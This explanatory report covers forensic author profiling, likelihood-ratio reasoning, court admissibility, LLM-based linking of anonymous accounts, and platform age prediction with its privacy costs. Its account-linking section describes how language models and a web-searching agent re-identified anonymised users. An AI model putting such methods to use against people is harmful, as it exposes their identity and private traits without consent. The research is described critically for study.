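When police have a text but no suspect, a profile can suggest where to look. Roger Shuy, an American linguist, examined a ransom note that mentioned a bin on "the devil strip" at a street corner. The term means the strip of grass between the pavement and the road. According to Grant (2022, *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*), Shuy recognised it as a sign that the writer had links to Akron, Ohio. One such term can narrow a search more than a long list of general writing habits,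 because few people outside one area use it.

The writer of the note also spelled "can" as "kan", which might suggest poor education. Roemling and Grieve (2024) point out in *Forensic Authorship Analysis* that the writer spelled harder words correctly and may have been trying to hide their identity.

The notes in the 1932 kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby show how hard it can be to tell real errors from faked ones. Selznick (2024), in *Forensic Linguistics*, examines one that capitalised the noun "Mony", put the dollar sign after the amount, and used "anyding" for "anything" and "gut" for "good". These features suggest a German speaker, and such clues counted heavily against Bruno Hauptmann, a German immigrant who was convicted and sentenced to death. But the writer also spelled "signature" and "indication" correctly while misspelling "where" and "police", and wrote a complex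 sentence in English word order, so Selznick notes that a linguist could take the errors as deliberate. With only this note, two experts could reasonably reach opposite conclusions. The kidnapper sent thirteen notes, which would have allowed a more reliable analysis.

The best-documented profile is of the Unabomber, whose bombs killed and maimed people in the United States. In 1995 Shuy analysed his anonymous 35,000-word manifesto and concluded that the writer was between 40 and 60, was a native English speaker, had grown up around Chicago and had read the *Chicago Tribune*. Shuy thought the writer was probably white, but did not rule out that he was African-American. The bomber was Theodore Kaczynski, a white man of 53 from the Chicago area, and Grant calls the profile remarkably accurate.

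The profile must also have fitted hundreds of thousands of other people. Kaczynski was identified instead when his family recognised his ideas and style in the manifesto, which two newspapers had printed. They gave the FBI letters he had written, and the agent James Fitzgerald compared these with the manifesto at more than 600 points. One match was an unusual form of a proverb, in which people can't "eat" their cake and "have it too". The FBI used the comparison to get a warrant to search Kaczynski's cabin, where agents found bomb-making materials. His lawyers challenged the warrant with the help of the linguist Robin Lakoff, but the court ruled that the language evidence was enough to justify the search.

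A search warrant requires much less proof than a conviction. Even so, the FBI relied on a comparison with one man's known writings, rather than a profile, to get its warrant.

### How traits narrow a pool of candidates

Each trait in a profile narrows the pool of candidates, and rare traits narrow it the most. Traits that tend to occur together narrow it less than their separate rates suggest. Suppose an unknown writer lives in a city of 200,000 adults, and the profile describes a female nurse in her thirties with a child at school. The numbers in this table are invented.

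| Trait added | Share of all adults | People left if the traits were unrelated | People actually left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1 in 50 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| In her thirties | 1 in 5 | 400 | 720 |
| Child at school | 1 in 4 | 100 | 432 |

The last column assumes that nine in ten nurses are women, and that three in five of the women in their thirties have a child at school. Once police know that the writer is a nurse, learning that she is a woman removes only 400 candidates, instead of the 2,000 it would remove if half of nurses were women. Someone who multiplied the four shares would expect 100 candidates, but the true number is more than four times as high. The traits may also not be separate findings, since a language model may have guessed "woman" because the writer is a nurse.

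Each trait may also be wrong. If each has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An investigator who rules out everyone who doesn't match all four traits would therefore rule out the real writer about a third of the time. It is safer to use the profile to decide whom to investigate first.

Exact facts narrow a pool much faster. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postal code, birth date and gender single out 87% of the US population. The exact birth date matters most, because there are about 29,000 possible birth dates for people under 80. A profile from short posts usually gives an age band and a town at best, unless the writer has posted something like a birthday message.

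A common trait can still be useful when there are few suspects. Selznick compares this to blood types. About 40 million people have the rarest type, AB-negative, but if only three people could have committed a crime and only one of them has the type found at the scene, the match is strong evidence. The same is true of a dialect word, provided the real writer is among the suspects. Grant says the police, not the linguist, are responsible for showing that. The linguist can then give an opinion, conditional on the police being right, about which suspect most likely wrote the text.

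### Reporting the weight of the evidence

Grant recommends that an expert answer two questions about the findings, which together give the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the findings if the defendant wrote the text / probability of the findings if someone else wrote it

Features common in both the defendant's writing and everyone else's give a likelihood ratio near 1, so they provide almost no evidence. The same ratio can be used to compare other pairs of claims, such as "an adult wrote this" and "a child wrote this". The example detector flags 84.3% of adults and 15.7% of children, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 84.3/15.7, or about 5.4, in favor of an adult author.

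This ratio is the same in every row of the base-rate table, although the share of correct flags ranges from 0.5% to 84.3%. An expert who tells a court that the writer is "84% likely to be an adult" has assumed that half of such writers are adults, and that assumption does not come from analyzing the language. The expert should say that the result is about five times as probable if an adult wrote the messages as if a child did. The judge or jury can then combine this with the other evidence.

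The ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to about 10, because the plausible range for accuracy in the small school test is 74% to 91%.

A profile is usually much weaker evidence against a named person than it appears. Suppose a classifier that is right 82% of the time classifies the writer of a threat as a man, and the defendant is a man. If he wrote it, the probability of this result is 82%. If someone else did, and half of the possible writers are men, the probability is 50%, so the likelihood ratio is 1.64. Even if it were certain that the writer was a man, the ratio would only be 2.

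Combining traits can raise the likelihood ratio considerably. If the profile of the nurse is entirely correct and fits 432 of the city's 200,000 adults, its ratio is 463, though 431 other people fit it equally well. An expert who treated the traits as unrelated would report a ratio of 2,000, overstating the evidence more than fourfold.

Likelihood ratios can also confuse people. Grant cites research in which both judges and forensic scientists understood them poorly. In other experiments, students acting as jurors tended to treat weak evidence of guilt as a reason to think the defendant less likely to be guilty. Jurors would often make this mistake with weak ratios such as 1.64.

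Researchers are still working out how to calculate likelihood ratios for language evidence. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) and *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) both calculate them for who wrote a text, not for the writer's age or gender.

### Testing on comparable texts

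To calculate a likelihood ratio, an expert needs error rates from validation, which means running the method on texts by known writers and counting the mistakes. Grant stresses that these texts must resemble those in the case. He compares using texts that don't resemble them to working out the weather on a particular day in the Middle Ages with a model that works well on modern weather. The model might be wrong because the climate has changed.

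A method for profiling the sender of a 60-word phone threat should be tested on short, hostile phone messages in the same language and from about the same period. Some of the test messages should come from writers who tried to disguise themselves, if the sender may have done so. The method's accuracy on users with 100 tweets each would be weak evidence of its accuracy on this threat. Grant cites a finding that standard authorship methods perform poorly on texts of fewer than 500 words, and most forensic texts are short.

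A method's measured error rate can depend heavily on the data used to test it. Peersman's method for joined posts worked well on honest Netlog users but failed in the chat room, so an expert who had tested it only on Netlog would have given a court an error rate that was far too low.

The test also needs to include both writers who fake their age and writers who don't. In a case about an adult posing as a 14-year-old, the expert needs to know how often the method identifies such adults as adults and how often it mistakes real 14-year-olds in similar chats for adults. A single overall accuracy score does not provide these two rates.

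Validating software doesn't protect against bias in the person using it. Grant describes a study in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints from their own earlier cases. When the researchers added a misleading story about where the prints came from, the examiners contradicted their earlier judgement in two thirds of cases. A linguist who knows that the suspect is a 45-year-old from Leeds may similarly notice every northern word and overlook the other words.

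Grant's first big case carried this risk. In 2004, London police told him they had arrested an important terrorist and would have to release the man in 40 hours unless they could prove he had written a certain document. Grant now believes he had compromised his analysis before starting it. To reduce this risk, an analyst can write the profile before learning anything about a suspect.

### What courts have accepted

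Grant writes that in most jurisdictions courts will never admit a profile of a writer's background and that investigators treat it as intelligence. Linguistic evidence that reaches a court usually compares a disputed text with the known writings of one person.

In the United States, judges can ask whether researchers have tested the expert's method and published it after peer review, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use and whether other specialists accept it. These are the Daubert factors, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case. They are flexible, and judges apply them unevenly. English courts ask whether the evidence has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. In *On Admissible Linguistic Evidence*, Coulthard considered whether linguistic evidence that an English court had accepted would also be admissible in the United States.

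American courts have often let linguists compare texts while restricting what they may conclude. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), the court let an FBI profiler point out similarities between the defendant's writings and the disputed documents, but not tell the jury who wrote the disputed documents. An Illinois court took the same approach in *People v. Coleman* (2014) and let a linguist for the other side point out differences.

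Of the nine later authorship decisions that Selznick lists, six accepted testimony from linguists, with varying limits. In *Kleiman v. Wright* (2020), the linguist was allowed to say that the disputed and known documents probably had the same author. In a 2019 California case, a linguist testified that a prisoner had more likely than not been wrongly named as the author of incriminating documents. Both statements go further than a likelihood ratio, because the probability that someone wrote a text also depends on the other evidence.

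The closest of these cases to age profiling is *United States v. Causey* (2022), which reached a US military appeals court. The defendant had chatted online with an undercover agent who posed as a 13-year-old. The defence wanted a linguist to testify that the agent's language did not fit that age. According to Selznick, the court considered the testimony irrelevant because the issue was whether the defendant himself believed he was talking to an adult. This distinction fits the Isis experiment, where most pupils failed to recognise adults posing as children whom the software could identify. An expert may find adult features in messages that an ordinary reader would take for a child's.

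The ruling in *Causey* did not settle whether age profiling is reliable enough for a court. In the Scottish case *Young v. HM Advocate* (2013), the court did rule on the reliability of another kind of inference from behaviour. It rejected evidence that linked crimes to one offender by the way he had committed them, because the scientific basis was insufficient.

### Comparing the style of two personas

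Investigators may also want to know whether one person is behind several accounts, or several people behind one. The Isis toolkit tests for this by comparing stylistic "fingerprints", made up of the style measures it also uses to estimate age and gender. For each measure, the software divides both values by the larger one. If one persona uses four exclamation marks per 100 words and another uses three, their scores are 1 and 0.75. The software then gives more weight to the more informative measures and draws both sets of scores on one chart, where a large overlap suggests a single writer.

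An investigator can compare an account's messages from different periods to check whether several people share it. The toolkit also records when accounts are online, which may reveal a suspect switching between them.

Rashid and colleagues illustrate the method by comparing one new text with the chats of four people, and the text overlaps most with the right person's chats. An investigator needs to know how often two different people's texts overlap that much, which one example cannot show. Comparing 1,000 accounts with one another involves 499,500 pairs, so a false match rate of 1% would produce about 5,000 wrong links. Differences in the writing within one account are also ambiguous, because the same person may write differently to a child and to an accomplice.

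In *Online paedophile tactics exposed in forensic linguistic study* (2018), an official at Britain's National Crime Agency says that linguistic analysis can help identify offenders and show when one offender is using several personas.

Software can also search a large collection for other posts by the same writer. Grant describes experiments by Kredens and colleagues on forum messages, in which the program returned a ranked list of likely authors. The table shows how often the right author was among the first 30.

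| Authors in the collection | Search with one post | Search with 50 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 114,000 | 47.9% | 89.7% |
| 588,000 | 19.2% | 45.1% |

A list of 30 names that includes the right one about half the time is a useful lead but would be poor evidence against anyone on it.

### Linking accounts with language models

Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could link accounts by what people reveal about themselves, rather than mainly by writing style. A model summarises each account, software finds the candidates with the most similar summaries, and stronger models compare the closest ones and decide whether to name a match. The researchers did not publish their code or the processed data.

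They needed pairs of profiles that they knew belonged to the same person, and used three sources:

- **LinkedIn and Hacker News.** The researchers found users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profile. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts and then tried to match the profiles again.
- **Reddit film forums.** They treated each user's posts in the largest film forum as one account and the same user's posts in smaller film forums as another. The models saw only which films each user had discussed, when, and what they thought of them.
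- **Reddit over time.** They divided each user's comments into an earlier and a later account, with a gap of a year between them.

The table shows recall, here the share of users matched correctly, at two levels of precision.

| Test | Users to match | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Hacker News | 987 | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
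| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Reddit over time | 5,000 | 10,000 | up to 68% | about a third |

An older method that compared lists of attributes had only 0.1% recall on LinkedIn and Hacker News at these levels of precision. On the same test, the newer system's recall at 90% precision fell only from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 59% with 30,000.

The amount of overlap between two accounts mattered much more. In the film test, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% for those who had mentioned at least ten.

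The researchers also gave anonymised profiles to an AI agent that could search the web, which cost one to four dollars per profile. It named 226 of 338 Hacker News users correctly and 25 incorrectly. It did less well on Reddit users who had discussed their careers, naming 9 of 36 correctly and 1 incorrectly.

Most of these people had not tried to hide, and many had published the link to their real name themselves. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such users are probably easier to identify than average. The two halves of one Reddit history are also more alike than a person's official and secret accounts would be. The only people in the tests whose identities had really been withheld were scientists in a published set of interviews. The agent named 11 of 33 such scientists, and the researchers judged nine of those matches correct, although they could not fully confirm them.

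None of the tests measures how often the system would link the accounts of someone who deliberately keeps them separate, by discussing different subjects on each or inventing facts for one of them. The film results suggest that recall would be low for users whose accounts have little in common. A system that matches personal details may also name the wrong person if an offender borrows a stranger's job, town and hobbies for a persona.

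Every user in the table had a true match among the candidates, but an investigator often can't know whether a suspect has another account. Suppose a system correctly matches 50% of users who have a second account, names the wrong account for 5% of them, and names an account for 5% of users who have none. If everyone has a second account, 91% of its matches are right. If one user in ten has one, 50% are right, and if one in 100 has one, 9% are.

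Lermen and colleagues estimate that a stricter threshold would avoid this problem, with recall of about 9% at 90% precision even if only one user in 10,000 has a match. Their test was too small to support this estimate. To reach 90% precision at that base rate, the system could wrongly match only about one in a million users without a second account, and they tested 5,000 such users. Even if none of those 5,000 were wrongly matched, the true rate of false matches could plausibly be as high as six in 10,000, in which case fewer than 2% of the matches would be right.

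An investigator can still use a proposed link as a lead, because it comes with details to check, such as a shared employer or hobby. Those details produced the match, so confirming it requires evidence the system was not given, such as the platform's login records.

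## Checking the ages users give on platforms

Platforms check claimed ages on a much larger scale than the police do. A child who enters an adult's date of birth gets an adult's account, and for a long time platforms had few other checks. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, asked eight platforms about their practices between January and July 2024 and found that many asked new users only for a date of birth. According to eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026), the regulator estimated that about 1.3 million 8- to 12-year-olds in Australia may have used social media that year.

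Many of these children probably lie only when they sign up, so software can profile their posts as it would an honest user's. Platforms also have data that outside analysts lack, such as when a user is online, so their age estimates combine author profiling with other evidence.

### What Instagram looks for

Meta, which owns Instagram, Facebook and Threads, puts users under 18 into restricted "Teen Accounts". In April 2025 it began testing software in the United States to find teenagers who had given an adult birth date. It later extended the system to Canada, the UK and Australia, and in 2026 to Brazil and the EU. On 9 November 2026 it announced that the system would cover Instagram users worldwide. EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* (2026) reports that Meta expects the expansion to bring millions more teenagers under the restrictions.

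Meta's post *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (May 2026) gives the fullest account of the clues to a user's age. It describes software that reads whole profiles, including posts, comments, captions and bios, for signs such as birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades. Some of these clues come from other people, such as a friend who writes "happy 15th" under a photo.

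In some countries the software also examines photos and videos, which helps when an account contains little text. eWeek reported that the visual cues included height and bone structure. In July Meta corrected its post to say that the software uses no biometric data and recognises only general visual patterns that suggest someone underage is in the picture. A photo is weak evidence of who runs an account, because a mother's account may be full of pictures of her 12-year-old.

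Meta also estimates age from users' "activity", which it doesn't define. Its post doesn't mention friends or followers as a signal, though "activity" could include them. In Australia, it also uses an age range supplied by Apple, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *Meta uses AI to place millions of teens in age-appropriate Instagram accounts* (2026).

### What happens to a flagged account

If the software classifies a user as probably between 13 and 17, Instagram applies the Teen Account settings, whatever the birth date on the profile. These settings limit who can send the user messages and filter sensitive content. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them.

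If the software classifies a user as probably under 13, Meta deactivates the account and deletes it unless the user proves their age. The same kind of guess can make another user lose only some messages.

An adult whom Instagram mistakes for a teen can contest this in the app. When Instagram brought the system to Canada, the UK and Australia, users could appeal with a selfie or an identity document, which the outside company Yoti checked, according to Particle News' *Instagram expands AI age checks to auto-move suspected teens into Teen Accounts*. Ruchica S, in *Instagram’s AI Thinks You’re a Teen. How Do You Prove It Wrong?*, notes that correcting a birth date and challenging a classification are separate steps. An adult whose profile already shows the right date has to respond to the notice or use the app's support pages.

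The checks that Meta describes look for users who are younger than they claim. An adult who claims to be 14 would get a Teen Account, so these checks don't address the false personas studied in the Isis and Flemish experiments.

### ChatGPT and other networks

OpenAI has a similar system for ChatGPT, where children also claim to be adults, although it is not a social network. The table compares the signals the two companies have described.

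| Kind of signal | Instagram | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Birthdays, school grades and similar clues | General topics of conversation |
| Pictures | Visual cues to age, in some countries | None mentioned |
| Behaviour | "Activity", without details | Times of day, patterns of use over time |
| Account | Birth date | Stated age, how long the account has existed |
| Other people | Comments, reports of underage users | None mentioned |
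| Device | Apple's age range, in Australia | None mentioned |

The ChatGPT signals come from OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* and its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Most of them concern how people use the service rather than what they write. That is a little surprising, because ChatGPT users write a great deal and often say directly that they have homework to finish. But OpenAI gives its list only as examples, and neither company says how much weight each signal carries, so outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT's estimate depends mostly on the topics people discuss or on when they use the service.

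When ChatGPT's system classifies a user as a minor, the user keeps the account but gets the version for teenagers, along with an email and a prompt to verify their age. Adults wrongly classified as minors can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* lists Roblox, Substack and Reddit among Persona's other customers, along with an "experiment" by the chat platform Discord.

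YouTube also estimates users' ages with AI and asks adults it has mistaken for minors to prove their age. According to the Australian regulator, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and the streaming site Twitch were already using software to look for users under 13 in 2024. The regulator did not list Meta's platforms, which is why eWeek described the May 2026 announcement as Meta catching up.

### Why behaviour is harder to fake than words

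A teenager who knows that software reads captions can stop mentioning school. Changing the record of an account's behaviour is much more difficult.

Users can't backdate an account, so its age can help check the age they give. If someone opened an Instagram account 12 years ago and was at least 8 at the time, they are at least 20 now. A long history is therefore strong evidence that the user is an adult, unless the account has changed hands, but a new account could belong to someone of any age. Account age is weaker evidence on newer services. ChatGPT opened to the public in late 2022, so a user who joined at 13 in the first month could still be 17 in early December 2026.

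Activity times reflect a person's daily routine. Schoolchildren tend to be inactive during lessons, and to hide this they would have to change their habits for weeks. Contacts are hard to fake because other people control them. A 14-year-old with an adult birth date may still have mostly classmates as followers, and some of those classmates will have given their real ages. In the study of received tweets described earlier, messages from contacts gave a fair idea of a user's age.

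Honest adults can set off the same signals. For example, a 35-year-old teacher who joined last month might often mention year 9 homework and rarely be online before four in the afternoon. Her words and her hours both suggest a pupil, but both are explained by her job. Software that treats them as independent clues will overestimate the probability that she is a pupil.

### Error rates that companies have not published

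A platform's age estimates can miss teenagers or wrongly flag adults. Meta did not publish the rate of either error when it announced the visual checks in May 2026. eWeek noted that Meta also gave no breakdown by demographic group, no accuracy figures near the ages of 13, 16 and 18, and no clear explanation of whether a person reviews a flag before the restrictions apply. Meta claims that decisions on reports of underage users are more accurate when AI models help with the review than when humans do it alone, but it gives no numbers.

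OpenAI says that running the system helps it learn which signals improve accuracy, but its announcement gives no accuracy figure. A search found no error rates from YouTube, TikTok or Snapchat.

Meta reports that it has moved "millions" of accounts into the teen settings, but that number doesn't show how many of the accounts belong to teenagers or how many teenagers the software missed. Three million flagged accounts, for example, could belong to 2.9 million teenagers and 100,000 adults, or to two million teenagers and a million adults.

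The closest published substitutes are tests of other systems. The text-only classifier in the later Netlog study missed about a fifth of under-16s, and about a quarter of the users it classified as under 16 were older. A platform with more signals and newer models should do better, but how much better is unknown. eWeek cites a 2024 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, in which no program for estimating age from photos of faces clearly beat the others. Accuracy varied with image quality, age, sex and country of birth.

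Companies could easily publish the share of flagged users who later prove that they are adults. This is a minimum for the share of wrong flags, because some adults will accept the restrictions or leave rather than send a selfie. To measure how many teenagers it misses, a company would need users who had given false ages and whose real ages it had confirmed in some other way.

### What Australia's under-16 rules have shown

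Australia has the most evidence that doesn't come from the companies themselves. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required certain platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts. eSafety's March progress report, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), states that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by early March.

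These totals provide little information about age prediction. Without any prediction software, a platform can find a 14-year-old who has entered the right birth date, and one child can have accounts on several platforms. eSafety warns against using the numbers to judge whether a platform complied.

Surveys come closer to measuring how many children the platforms missed:

| Who answered | When | Had an account before the rules | Had one afterwards |
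|---|---|---|---|
| 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 | January–February 2026 | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| Children aged 10 to 15 (803 in the follow-up) | March–April 2026 | 52.4% | 42.1% |

The fall is 37% based on parents' reports and 20% based on children's. The figures cover different age ranges, and parents may also not know about every account. In a blog post about the second survey, eSafety reported that parents had become less aware of what their children did on social media since the rules began.

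Platforms also caused only part of the fall. Among parents whose child had an Instagram account before the rules, 69.1% reported that the child still had one. The share was almost the same for Snapchat and TikTok, 63.6% for Facebook and 48.5% for YouTube. When a child no longer had an account on any one of the platforms, 43.6% of parents gave removal by the platform as a reason, and others reported that the child or a parent had closed it. If that 43.6% also applied to Instagram alone, Instagram would have removed the accounts of only about 13% of the children who had one before the rules.

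Among parents whose children had kept an account, the most common reason, chosen by 66.8%, was that the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age. This fits what eSafety found when it questioned the companies. Some had decided not to use age prediction for the new rules even though they already had a model. Others were still introducing one, in some cases with very few signals. Some models took months to flag an account with high confidence. With a four-month wait, a child who is 15 years and 8 months old when monitoring starts would be 16 by the time the account is flagged.

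Age prediction can't work immediately on a new account, because the account has no history for the model to use. eSafety therefore wants platforms to check ages in other ways near sign-up, and found that most did not. Some companies that didn't trust their age prediction logged out every Australian user and asked them to prove their age.

The regulator also found problems with the follow-up checks. Software that estimates age from a face makes more mistakes near the age threshold, yet some platforms invited users who had already said they were 14 or 15 to take such a test. Some allowed ten or more attempts, although the software's makers generally recommend no more than five. Repeated attempts raise a child's chance of wrongly passing above the error rate for a single attempt. If each attempt wrongly passed a 15-year-old 20% of the time and the attempts were independent, 67% of 15-year-olds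 would pass within five attempts. Attempts with the same face are not independent, so the real increase is smaller.

Later surveys found that most children still used the platforms. *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 81.5% of the surveyed children had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, and *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds six months after the rules began. Neither figure measures the error rate of age prediction. The first is about twice the share of children with an account, so many must have used a platform without their own account.

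eSafety received some complaints from people aged 16 and over who had lost access, but it did not think wrongful lockouts were widespread on any platform. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since people who are locked out may complain to the platform instead of the regulator, or simply prove their age. Platforms that use no age prediction, or use it very cautiously, will also lock out few people aged 16 and over, but they will miss many younger users.

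According to The News' *Australia investigates tech giants over social media ban compliance*, Meta replied that the government's own trial of age-checking technology had found "natural error margins". That is a fair defence for a platform whose system misjudges 15-year-olds, but not for one that never checked them. In July eSafety said ineffective use of age checks appeared to be the main reason so many children still had accounts, and it was still investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

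### Where to set the threshold

A platform that flags more accounts will catch more teenagers and restrict more adults. How far to go depends on the harm each mistake does. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a user is a teenager, *T* is the harm of leaving a teenager in an adult account, and *A* is the harm of restricting an adult. Flagging is the better choice when the expected harm of not flagging, *pT*, is greater than the expected harm of flagging, (1 − *p*)*A*. This happens when

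p > A / (A + T)

If missing a teenager is four times as bad as restricting an adult, the platform should flag anyone whose probability of being a teenager is above 20%. About four in five users just above that threshold will be adults. Deactivating accounts needs a separate threshold. If deactivating an adult's account is twice as bad as missing a 12-year-old, the threshold for deactivation should be 67%. These thresholds only work if the probabilities match the real mix of users, and those from a model trained on equal-sized groups don't.

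Mistakes in age estimates may soon have more serious consequences in the United States. Under a proposed settlement with 48 states, Meta would limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them between midnight and 6 a.m., according to PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* (2026). Meta would also have to improve its age estimates. AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control* adds that parents could change some of the limits and that a court still had to approve the agreement. A 30-year-old whom Instagram mistook for a teenager would need to appeal rather than ask a parent to change the limits. This is a reason to set a higher threshold for classifying a user as a teenager, unless the limits help teenagers enough that missing one also becomes more harmful.

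Fines, by contrast, give platforms a reason to flag more people. AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) describes Australia's plan to raise the maximum fine for failing to keep children out from A$49.5 million to A$99 million. That fine is not for wrongly locking out people of 16 and over, though eSafety's guidance tells platforms to avoid doing so. Without published error rates, users can't tell how many adults a platform restricts as a result.

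The same plan lets the regulator demand documents from platforms and from the firms that check ages for them, which could reveal some error rates. The settlement with Meta would add independent oversight. The head of eSafety argued in November 2026 that company policies and assurances were not enough to show whether safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

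When a platform is unsure whether an account belongs to a teenager or an adult, it can ask for more evidence. eSafety recommends a series of such checks, each stronger than the last. Some platforms instead treat users of unknown age as adults. When a parent reports a child's account, these platforms' moderators look through it for signs of the child's age, and if they find none, they leave the account open without further checks.

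### Correcting a mistake costs personal data

The software estimates a user's age from information the platform already holds, but an adult it mistakes for a minor has to supply something new to correct this, usually a selfie or an identity document. Adults who don't want an outside company to have an image of their face or passport can only accept the restrictions or leave the platform.

OpenAI responds that the check is quick and simple and that Persona is a secure service. Biometric Update, a trade publication for the biometrics industry, objects that OpenAI describes the selfie check without plain words such as "biometrics" or "age verification". The companies can also point out that it may be worse to give up on prediction and check everyone, as some platforms did in Australia, because every adult then has to prove their age instead of only those the platform flags.

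Predicting age raises its own privacy problem, because the software has to read everyone's posts to find the teenagers. Biometric Update's *Meta uses AI profiling to infer user age, enforce teen restrictions* notes that the UK's data protection regulator classes this as profiling, and suggests that Meta may be using age checks as an excuse to give its AI access to more data. Biometric Update would prefer Meta to use an established age-checking firm. It covers the industry those firms belong to, so it is not neutral, but its description of the method matches Meta's own.

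Meta would rather have app stores verify ages once and pass the result to every app. It argues that this would be more private than separate checks, and it would also move the work and some of the blame to Apple and Google. Both companies have begun to offer something similar in Australia. Google's version gives an app only an age range, such as 16 to 17, with no birth date or identity document, and parents choose whether to share it. An app gets no signal if a child's parents haven't set this up, and it would get the wrong age range if the child borrowed a parent's phone or account. According to eWeek, eSafety found that 54% of the 8- to 12-year-olds on social media in Australia used an account belonging to a parent or carer.

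## Privacy harms and legal limits

Instagram notifies adults it mistakes for teenagers and lets them appeal. Most people whose traits software infers from their posts get neither a notice nor a way to appeal, because whoever profiles them has no reason to tell them. A correct inference can reveal something the user kept private, and a wrong one can lead someone to act on false information. People who expect either harm may also post less.

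### Correct inferences

A correct guess harms users when it reaches someone they would not have told, such as an employer who learns of a pregnancy. Even a trait that most people don't consider private can be harmful to reveal, for example the town where a woman is hiding from a violent former partner.

It is hard to find documented cases where software inferred a trait from someone's posts and harm followed, partly because the people profiled seldom learn of it. The best-known legal example involves an inference that anyone could make without software. Lithuania required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner. Readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from the two names. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the Court of Justice of the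 EU called this a serious interference with private life. It noted that combining such details gives a detailed picture of a person, and that publishing them could expose people to targeted advertising or even crime.

Trivial facts can also help someone break into an account, because websites often ask for a pet's name or a place of birth when a user forgets a password. Mireshghallah and Li describe how ChatGPT's research mode searched for and found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment in a web page's code. A language model can often infer a place of birth from posts.

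### Wrong inferences

In October 2017 a Palestinian building worker posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police, who were monitoring social media, arrested him and questioned him for several hours before they realised the mistake. *Haaretz* reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. This was a translation error, but a wrong guess about a user's traits can do the same damage if officers act on it before checking.

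The harm from inferring a personal trait depends on how people use the result. A wrong age on Instagram can make an adult miss some messages, while a wrong nationality in a police file could do much more harm. A false label can also be as dangerous as a true one. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a man whom software wrongly labels gay faces the same risk as a man it labels correctly.

### Posting less

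People who think someone is drawing conclusions from their posts can protect themselves by keeping quiet. Since 2019 the United States has asked most visa applicants for the social media usernames they used in the previous five years, and in June 2025 it told student visa applicants to make their profiles public. In October 2025 three US trade unions sued the government, alleging that it used AI and other automated tools to search for visa holders with views it disliked. The unions said members had deleted posts or stopped posting as a result. These are one side's claims, and they don't show how many people changed their behaviour.

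Chilling effects have been measured better for reading than for posting. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after news of US mass surveillance broke in June 2013. Those readers feared being watched, which differs somewhat from fearing inference. Fear of inference should discourage more kinds of speech, because people who are afraid of being watched can avoid risky subjects, but it's hard to know which subjects are risky when even a post about a tram can reveal the writer's town.

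### Why consent and anonymity protect poorly

Privacy rules often rely on people agreeing to the use of their data. A user who posts publicly has agreed to let strangers read the post, but it's much less clear that they have agreed to let a stranger's software combine ten years of posts to estimate their income. The Reddit comments that GPT-4 profiled in 2023 were written from 2012 to 2016, when their writers couldn't have known that such a model would exist.

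People also need some idea of what they are agreeing to before they can consent. Wang and Feamster's participants could barely tell what a model would infer from a comment, so they would have learned little from a warning that "your posts may reveal personal information."

Some of the evidence about a user comes from friends who were never asked for consent. A friend who writes "happy 15th" reveals the user's age, and the user's consent doesn't cover what friends post. Mireshghallah and Li classify the victims of inference as bystanders, since the person profiled usually isn't a customer of the company whose model is used. Even customers get weak protection. By September 2025, all four large AI providers that Mireshghallah and Li examined trained on consumers' conversations unless users opted out. With two of them, rating an answer with a thumbs up or down could give the provider the whole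 conversation even after the user had opted out.

Users who post anonymously can still reveal traits through what they write. If applicants have to list their accounts, an employer can reject everyone whose posts suggest a chronic illness without knowing who "nightshift_jo" is. These traits can also help identify the user, as the experiments on account linking showed. Tools that rewrite posts help with future posts, but they can't remove copies that other people have already made.

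### When people accept inferences about themselves

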